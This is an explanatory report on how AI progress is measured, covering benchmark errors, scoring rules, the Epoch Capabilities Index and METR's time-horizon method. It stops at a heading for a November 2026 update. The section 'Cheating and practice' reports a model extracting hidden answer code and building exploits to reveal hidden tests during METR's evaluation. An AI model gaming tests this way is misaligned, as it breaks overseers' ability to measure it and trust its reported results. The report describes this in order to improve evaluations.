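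The rise from 5% to 97.6% also spans two versions of the test. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026 after an audit found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The corrections hardly matter to someone choosing between models, but they account for some of the 14-month rise. The models clearly improved as well, since Astra beat GPT-5.5 by more than 20 points on the corrected problems.

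### Faulty questions and test settings

Errors in a benchmark are most misleading near the top of its range. Suppose 10% of the official answers are wrong. A model that gets 95% of the questions right scores about 85.5%, and one that gets 99% right scores about 89.1%. The better model makes one-fifth as many mistakes, but on a chart progress appears to have stalled just below 90%.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, asks a model to fix 500 real problems in open-source software, then runs hidden tests on each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a programmer who fixed all 500 problems correctly could still fail about 82. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Because this exposure raises scores while the faulty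 tests lower them, adding a fixed number of points can't correct the old scores.

Faulty questions, or "fantastic bugs", can also move weaker models up the rankings, move better ones down and lead developers to fund the wrong projects (Stanford, 2025). Epoch AI has begun to audit other organisations' benchmarks. By October 2026, it had graded one as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge another four (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026).

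Even a sound benchmark gives different results under different settings. Software packages for running GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, differ in how they word the prompt and how much randomness they allow in the answers. The Decoder reports that the same model scored from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved scores by up to 11 points.

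A benchmark may not measure the ability it is named after. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a review of benchmarks for language models, found that roughly half test something abstract, such as "reasoning", without a clear and uncontested definition of it. Only half include an argument that they measure what they are supposed to. 38% reuse questions from existing tests or exams, which makes it more likely that models have memorised some of the answers.

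### Scoring rules and emergent abilities

The scoring rule can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. Suppose a question takes ten steps, a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Correct answers |
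|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Going from 80% to 95% per step is a gain of 15 points by one scoring rule and 49 by the other. The earlier gain from 50% to 80% is small in the right-hand column. On a test of 100 such questions, a model with 50% accuracy per step would most likely score zero, the same as a model with no ability on the task.

A well-known dispute concerned this effect. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Arithmetic was one of their examples. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on it until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then their scores rose sharply.

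Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that most of these leaps came from the scoring. They rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give partial credit for nearly correct answers, and the scores improved smoothly with model size. Larger test sets also showed that the small models had been getting a few answers right. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only for picking the right option in a multiple-choice question. Schaeffer and his co-authors also made image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

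Wei's group had already acknowledged that exact matching could hide gradual progress, but pointed out that scores also jumped on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer that a single error could make wrong. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. The lack of partial credit therefore explains many of the jumps, probably most, but not all.

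The leaps still matter, because someone who needs a ten-step job done without supervision cares about the whole job, and on that measure the improvement is sudden. Partial credit is useful because it gives some warning. A forecaster who knows that accuracy per step has reached 80% and is heading for 95% can predict the leap from 11% to 60% on the whole job, if the job divides into steps and mistakes are roughly independent. A model that checks its work would do better than predicted, and the prediction would also be off for a model that gets confused after its first mistake.

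### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Because individual benchmarks are short-lived, Epoch AI combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As models outgrow an easy benchmark, the index relies on a harder one, and models tested on both link the two. Epoch AI's *Overview* reports that the ECI includes 41 benchmarks.

The ECI uses the logistic curve from item response theory, with a discrimination for each benchmark:

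score = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one discrimination. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates discrimination with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). ARC-AGI has a discrimination of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a discrimination of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points. WeirdML therefore stays useful for longer, but it separates similar models less clearly.

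A computer estimates all these numbers from benchmark scores. The original version, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started with every model equally capable and every benchmark equally difficult, then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. It used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

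The method can compare two models that have never taken the same test. For example, suppose Model A took only Test 1, Model B only Test 2, and Model C both. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume both tests have a discrimination of 1.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | – | 2 |
| Model B | – | 73% | 3 |
| Model C | 50% | 12% | 0 |

If we set C's capability at 0, Test 1's difficulty is also 0, because C scored 50% on it. C scored 12% on Test 2, which puts its capability 2 units below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 2. A scored 88% on Test 1, so its capability is 2 units above that test's difficulty, at 2. B scored 73% on Test 2, so its capability is 1 unit above that test's difficulty, at 3. B therefore has a higher capability than A, although A has the higher percentage.

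The comparison depends entirely on C. If C had scored 27% on Test 2, perhaps because its developer had trained it on similar questions, the test's difficulty would come out as 1 and B's capability as 2, the same as A's. If the discriminations were also unknown, the four scores wouldn't be enough to solve the example, because there would be five unknown numbers even after fixing the zero point and the unit. Another model that had taken both tests would add two scores and only one unknown, which is just enough. In the real index, many models connect most pairs of benchmarks, so a single odd score distorts the results much less.

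The current index fits the same curve with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each estimate. A model's published ECI is the average of its plausible values, reported with a 90% interval. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjustments such as rescaling every benchmark to a common range. Scores outside that band are consistent with a wide range of capabilities.

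Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, so neither has a margin of error. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two.

Since one calculation produces all the scores, new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had set a record of 161, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI later listed the two models at 162.5 and 161.7. Their 90% intervals, 159 to 166 and 159 to 165, overlap too much to show which model is more capable. Many headlines announce a new ECI record based on a difference this small.

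### What the index inherits from its benchmarks

The index can't correct for a fault that most of its benchmarks share. If developers train their models to do well on benchmarks in general, every model's estimated capability rises and nothing in the data shows the problem. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the index understates the gap between open and closed models. Developers can also publish only their best results. Epoch AI counters this by running some of the tests itself and by adding results from independent leaderboards, which report scores whether they are high or low.

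The index uses each benchmark's average score rather than results on individual questions, so it depends on how the questions are grouped into benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, although the questions are the same. An index built from nine maths benchmarks and one office-work benchmark would likewise mostly measure maths. The paper says that its own selection of benchmarks probably leans towards maths and reasoning.

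The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is hard to estimate when nearly every model scores close to zero. The curve is almost flat there, so a very high difficulty estimate fits the scores about as well as an extremely high one. According to the paper, its method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. The estimates should improve once some models score in the middle of the range, but until then they are a poor basis for predicting when models will score highly.

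The formula assumes that a capable enough model can score 100%. If errors in the questions or answer key cap a benchmark at 90%, the calculation underestimates either the capability of the best models or the benchmark's discrimination. This is a good reason for Epoch AI to audit benchmarks as well as add new ones.

The logistic curve also can't suit every scoring rule. In the ten-step example, the improvements in accuracy per step from 50% to 80% and from 80% to 95% are about the same size on the logistic scale, at 1.4 and 1.6 units. When whole answers are scored instead, the same improvements are 4.8 and 2.5 units. A higher discrimination could account for the change if both improvements grew by the same factor, but they don't, so the calculation can fit both scoring rules only approximately.

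### How well it predicts

The statistical model behind the index accounts for an average of 71% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. It was fitted to these same scores, so this shows that one number per AI model summarises the data well, which is an easier test than predicting new results. The ranking broadly matches what people report from using the AI models, and the index agrees fairly well with METR's time horizon, which comes from different data.

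The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on that scale and 130 on the ECI, while GPT-5 scores 2.65 and 150, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points and the yearly gain is about 13 points. Extending this trend gave a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028, or about 192 on today's ECI.

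*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also checked what the same method would have predicted in September 2024. It would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, because reasoning models arrived just then and set all the later records. The paper chose that date as the worst case, so the modest error is encouraging, though a one-year test can't show how accurate the method is over four years.

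The forecast to 2028 already looks low. It implied an ECI of about 167 for November 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by then. Weeks earlier, Mantell and Stewart had put Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. The 7-point excess equals about half a year of progress at the forecast rate. Rounding cannot explain it, but it comes from one model, and estimates for the newest models are among the least certain. Fable 5's interval, for example, was about 3 points in either direction.

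### Looking for a change of pace

Forecasters would like to know quickly if progress speeds up, for instance because AI has begun to do much of the research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how quickly the index could reveal this, using simulated data with a known acceleration. The simulated models improved steadily, then two, four or eight times as fast, and were scored on benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty. The paper added noise to the scores, estimated capabilities from the scores alone, and fitted two straight lines to the estimates, meeting at the best-fitting date. The method reported an acceleration if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

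With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all the models sped up. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the change did. Raising the noise from half to four times the moderate level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated progress was perfectly steady, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in some conditions. Suppose the method never misses a real acceleration, and there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled in pace. In 1,000 such cases, the method would raise 100 correct alarms and 342 false ones, so only 23% of its alarms would be correct. The paper recommends using the method to decide when to investigate further, which seems about right.

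On the real data, the best-fitting break came in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units per year (about 8 ECI points) before the break and 0.689 units per year (about 16 points) after it. The rate increased by a factor of 1.95, just short of the paper's threshold of 2. The break came several months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so those models can't fully explain the acceleration unless the method got the date slightly wrong.

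Epoch AI's current figures, 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others, show a similar difference, but between two kinds of model instead of two periods. The slower rate is especially hard to estimate precisely. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has an ECI of 126, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and its ECI is fixed at 130, so the interval is consistent with a gain of anywhere from 0 to 9 points.

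Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's code to make its own index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the scores aren't comparable with the published ECI. METR used Anthropic's data to find that the pace of progress had nearly doubled since October 2025. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data on unreleased models makes this finding convincing. With public models alone, a sceptic could see a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived and an otherwise unchanged pace. Outsiders who rely on public scores may therefore be late to notice a real acceleration.

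### One general ability or several

The ECI gives each model a single number, which makes sense only if models that are better at one thing are usually better at others, and on the whole they are. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Benchmarks in different categories, such as maths and coding, agreed nearly as well (median 0.68) as benchmarks in the same category (median 0.79).

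Some of this agreement comes from the passage of time. Suppose maths and vision skills are unrelated, but developers improve both every year. Nearly every 2026 model would then beat nearly every 2023 model at both, so the two sets of scores would rise together. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks with sparse data over long periods show higher correlations for this reason. A fairer test would compare only models released at about the same time.

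Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation, similar to the 40% to 60% that the first component typically accounts for in tests of human mental ability. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, with GPQA Diamond at 0.30 and SWE-bench Verified at 0.23, so a model scores high on it by doing well across the benchmarks.

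The second component was much smaller and only borderline distinguishable from patterns in random data. It gave positive weights to operating a computer and other long practical tasks, and negative weights to understanding video and the hardest maths. A colleague of the author immediately recognised this as the profile of Anthropic's Claude. Five Claude models scored highest on it, and GPT-5 and several other OpenAI models scored lowest. The *Rosetta Stone* paper had noted the same pattern in individual results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on coding than its overall capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test of recognising places from images.

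Few models had been tested on every benchmark, so many scores were missing. The analysis estimated each one from the scores of the five most similar models. This probably makes the first component look somewhat more dominant, because a model that was strong overall but unexpectedly weak on a missing test would be given a strong score like those of similar models. Other researchers, using different data, have reached different answers. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors behind language models' results, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, while David Ilić found a single general factor.

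For a forecaster, why scores rise together matters more than how many components there are. Epoch AI's article describes two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so developers who improve it raise performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one.

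The two explanations lead to different forecasts, though. If the deep explanation is right, a higher ECI should bring improvement even on tasks that no benchmark covers and no developer has trained for. If the contingent one is right, progress will reach only the tasks that developers spend money on, and a fall in investment would slow it everywhere. The article takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't automatically become exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries is further evidence for this view.

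Some evidence favours the deep view. When researchers gave every model the same practice on a benchmark's training questions before testing it, a single component explained almost all the differences in scores. Much of the variation between otherwise similar models may therefore come from how well their developers prepared them for the benchmark. But the experiment only works on models that outsiders can train, which excludes the leading closed ones. It also removes the specialisation that the contingent view is about, because every model gets the same preparation.

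The best test for a deep general ability would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. If models' scores on it closely followed the ECI, that would be evidence that such an ability exists. It's hard to be sure that any benchmark qualifies, because developers don't publish what their models were trained on. People also pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so the well-known ones are a biased sample.

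Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a maths score of 160 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. For forecasting when AI will prove a certain kind of theorem, the maths index is more sensible to extrapolate than the general one, though it uses fewer benchmarks and is noisier.

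### Adding people to the scale

The case for a single capability axis is weakest when the comparison includes people. Most people do almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and on the Visual Physics Comprehension Test, which asks where a ball will end up, but they do little better than guessing on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Many models show the opposite pattern. A single axis can't fit both results, because the person would have to be more capable than the model to explain the puzzle scores and less capable to explain the science scores, whatever difficulty and discrimination each benchmark is assigned.

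A version of the index from late August 2026 deals with this by estimating four abilities for each test-taker. It includes nine levels of human performance, from an average person to a committee of experts in the relevant field. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The four abilities found in the data correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. This version predicted scores left out of the calculation much better than a version with a single ability did.

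Models and people compare very differently on the four axes:

| Axis | Best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every human level |
| Long practical tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Below people, but nobody had tested the newest models |

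If the trends stay linear, the models would match an expert on the puzzles by spring 2027 and outperform the best individual people by mid-2028. On the practical tasks, they would outperform a committee of experts by mid-2027.

These dates are not robust. Only about 6% of the possible scores exist, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes. The researchers therefore had to add assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything and that each new model in a family usually improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently. In those runs, the best models were still below the average person on the puzzles and about to overtake every human level on the practical tasks.

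The science result is also less impressive than it sounds. The best model scored 95% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 81% for experts and 22% for skilled generalists, where guessing would score 25%. But every model since 2023 scored above all the human levels on the science axis, including models that nobody would trust to run a laboratory. The benchmarks behind this axis mostly test recall of facts from across a field, which even weak models do better than specialists.

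Four axes are still too few to describe everything that matters in a job, and adding more would require data that doesn't exist. The general ECI remains a reasonable summary of how models compare with each other on the kinds of tests developers care about. It is a much poorer guide to when they will match people, because a model can gain 20 points on it and still be worse than an average adult at something adults find easy.

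## METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which expresses capability in hours of skilled human work, a unit people already understand. An ECI score has no meaning outside the index, so nobody can tell from a 10-point gain what new things a model can do.

### From tasks to a curve

Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks from three collections. SWAA contributes 66 single steps of software work that take a person seconds. HCAST contributes 157 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, the longest of which take over a day of work. RE-Bench contributes 5 research problems in machine learning, such as finding a scaling law from small training runs. Every task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as pass or fail.

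METR hires professionals in these fields, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they attempt the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically gets about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR has too few usable times and uses an expert's estimate instead.

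METR then chooses a harness for each model, tries it out on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the model on every task in the suite six to eight times. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw instead of solving the task. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's passes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (human time / h)^β)

This is the logistic curve from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. METR fits h, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β, which sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The tasks belong to 79 families of similar problems, and METR reduces the weight of large families, so that a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

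Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

On the older suite, Time Horizon 1.0, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so 27/289 = (1/4)^(1/β), which makes β about 0.58. The curve then gives the model's chance of success at any length:

| Human time | Predicted success |
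|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The curve is so shallow that doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success on any task by 1.5, which raises a 50% chance to only 60%. Getting from 50% to 80% takes 3.4 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the forecast date for 80% reliability is therefore about 14 months later than the date based on the 50% horizon.

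The method can't reliably measure horizons at higher success rates. The same formula gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, but that figure is mostly a result of extending a curve defined by two numbers far beyond its data. Thomas Kwa, one of the main authors of the original study, estimated in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. Even the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. Because the same two numbers determine the whole curve, a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

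### What the horizon doesn't mean

Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go. A model can also run for days without finishing any task that would take a person an afternoon.

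A model can reliably complete some tasks at its 50% horizon and reliably fail others. GPT-5's horizon on the older suite was 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 systems in their data. In 83% of cases, a system's repeated runs on a task all passed or all failed. If the runs were independent, with the success rates METR's curve predicts, the figure would be about 60%. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests, and a user who learns which tasks a model can do will succeed much more than half the time.

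The people in the comparison also know nothing about a task beforehand. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the code would be faster. An employer can't hand every task shorter than the horizon to an AI, either. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that halving the number of human interventions may not halve the human labour, because the remaining failures tend to be harder to sort out.

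Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

### The series and its revisions

METR has never run all its models on one version of the suite. The first three values in this table come from the older suite, and METR joins them to the newer values to draw the long-term trend.

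| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1.1, before correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 53 minutes | 1.1, corrected |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1.1, corrected |
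| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 1.1, corrected |

METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January. Horizons in the joined series doubled every 196 days, the same as in the old series. On the new suite alone, they doubled every 131 days when measured from 2023 and every 89 days when measured from 2024. A doubling time of 196 days means growth by a factor of 3.6 in a year, compared with 7 for 131 days and 17 for 89 days.

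*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that release, put recent growth at about tenfold a year. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizeable share of compute spending. Epoch AI had reasoned similarly about post-training compute. METR's results up to November don't show the slowdown yet.

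When METR added longer tasks to its suite and removed flawed ones, individual models' scores also changed. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, about two-thirds of a doubling, although the model was the same.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The fitting program had penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a curve that is too shallow overestimates the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. For example, if a model succeeds on 70% of 4-hour tasks, its success rate falls to 50% at 13.4 hours with β at 0.7, but at 16.4 hours with β at 0.6. The correction cut the time horizon of Opus 4.6 from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes, and that of Opus 4.5 from 5 hours 20 minutes to 4 hours 53 minutes. Earlier models' horizons changed less, so the correction slightly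 reduced the apparent acceleration.

Other reasonable choices by METR would also lower the newest values. Alexander Barry, who explained the correction in a March 2026 note for METR, tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. He also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on a very easy task, so a few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve and move the 50% point further out.

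One of the simplest versions, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, best predicted results on unseen task families. A forecaster comparing two models would probably do better with that version than with METR's headline figures.

### Errors in the human times

The human times are estimates too, and they aren't very precise. Barry calculated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Averaging several attempts helps, but many of the longest tasks have no successful attempt to average.

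Because of random errors, the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose lengths METR overestimated, so a model that solves them gets credit for too many hours. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that the 50% horizons of the best models should be about 30% lower, although he couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. Treating every task above 8 hours as an 8-hour task lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

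METR leaves out failed attempts, which creates an error in the opposite direction. If one person finishes a task in three hours and another gives up after six, the recorded time is three hours, although the typical professional probably needs longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with failed attempts included, and horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Kwa defends METR's approach by arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length. That may justify leaving out some failures, but it is hard to believe that nobody failed because a task took too long.

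ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, even though the horizons changed a lot. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The series also spans 14.4 doublings, from GPT-2's 2 seconds to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, so an error of a factor of 2 in either value changes the average doubling time by only about 7%. Kwa also points out that GPT-2's exact horizon hardly affects the slope.

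An error that grows with task length would matter more. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, for example, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with public data and asked METR for the rest of the data. Kwa reports a related worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts, so a consistent error in estimating how long they take could have distorted the acceleration METR found in 2025.

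### The plateau between 2 and 30 minutes

Even if human times were measured perfectly, difficulty for AI might not rise evenly with them. Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's straight-line assumption against two alternatives. Both replace the line with a flexible curve that never falls and is the same for all 26 systems. The second also gives each task its own difficulty, lets tasks in the same family be unusually hard or easy together, and treats repeated runs on a task as partly redundant evidence.

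To compare the methods, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each method to four of the groups, and predicted the results on the fifth. Both alternatives did better than a straight line with a shared slope on all 12 measures of accuracy. This is good evidence that the alternatives are more accurate overall, but for most individual systems the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

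The improvement came mainly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. On the plateau, a small change in ability can change the horizon greatly. Suppose a system solves 49% of 2-minute tasks and 47% of 30-minute tasks, which puts its horizon just below 2 minutes. If an update adds 4 percentage points at every length, a gain that users would barely notice, the system solves 53% and 51%, and its horizon grows more than 15-fold, to above 30 minutes.

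All three methods give nearly the same curve for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian's correction therefore changes the estimates for 2023 and 2024 more than it changes a forecast that starts from today's best models.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the systems' estimated abilities without converting them to time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's fit uses each system's results on every task, so the plateau distorts its estimate of ability very little, but it does distort the conversion of that ability into minutes. METR's line on the plateau is therefore more trustworthy as a general score than as a literal task length.

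The same problem could recur at longer task lengths. Difficulty might rise slowly between tasks that take people a week and tasks that take a month if both consist of similar steps, or steeply if the month-long tasks depend on something models are bad at. A straight-line fit wouldn't reveal either pattern, and nobody can check until someone builds enough tasks of that length.

### The ceiling

METR can estimate a model's horizon well only if the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. Time Horizon 1.1 has few very long tasks and none over 30 hours. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, the data show roughly at what task length its success rate starts to fall but give little information about where it drops to 50%.

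METR calculates its margins of error by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the task families, tasks and runs, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. When a sample leaves out the few long tasks that a strong model failed, the fitted horizon rises sharply. For Opus 4.5, the 95% interval on the older suite ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. METR's David Rein told readers that the measurement really is "extremely noisy."

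A handful of tasks can determine the result at this level. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench problems. When Barry left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had passed four of the RE-Bench problems in 0% to 50% of runs, while Opus 4.6 passed them in 86% to 100%. Barry thought the scores were legitimate because Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation problems.

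Whether the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was unusually large or ordinary depends on five problems. With all tasks included, the horizon grew by 1.3 doublings in about ten weeks. With private tasks only, and assuming that Opus 4.5 stays near its published value, it grew by about 0.6 of a doubling, which is what a four-month doubling time predicts.

METR's next result, in May 2026, was even less precise. It gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview only a lower bound of 16 hours, and its chart carried the warning about measurements above 16 hours. At that time, METR's tracker also had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says it doesn't have the capacity to test every model, so a gap in the chart may mean only that METR didn't test the models released in that period.

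### Cheating and practice

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and ran into a different obstacle. The model kept cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness.

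The estimated horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success, while another treatment gives 71 hours. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. No choice is obviously neutral. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, although it may not have tried. Leaving out runs with cheating removes many of the model's likely failures if it cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard. The 11.3-hour figure seems the most useful for someone who wants work done as instructed, because a rigged result isn't what they asked for.

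METR thinks the harness's prompts also affect how often a model cheats, and reviewers can count only the cheating they detect. A difference in horizon between two models can therefore come partly from a difference in how often they cheat or in how well METR detects it.

Developers can also raise a model's horizon without breaking any rules by training it on tasks similar to METR's. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can mark the answers, as it can for all of METR's tasks. Kwa concedes that to avoid exaggerated scores, METR would essentially have to build more realistic training tasks than the laboratories build for themselves. In December 2025, the blogger shash42 argued that the plot was easy to game, even by accident, because METR had published the topics of its tasks and only 14 of them took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most that year.

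Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. Even if the same is true of every developer, practice on other programming and machine-learning problems would still make a model better at METR's tasks. That improvement is real, so the model's horizon isn't wrong, but it would be a mistake to assume that the model has improved equally at work nobody trained it for.

### The November 2026 update

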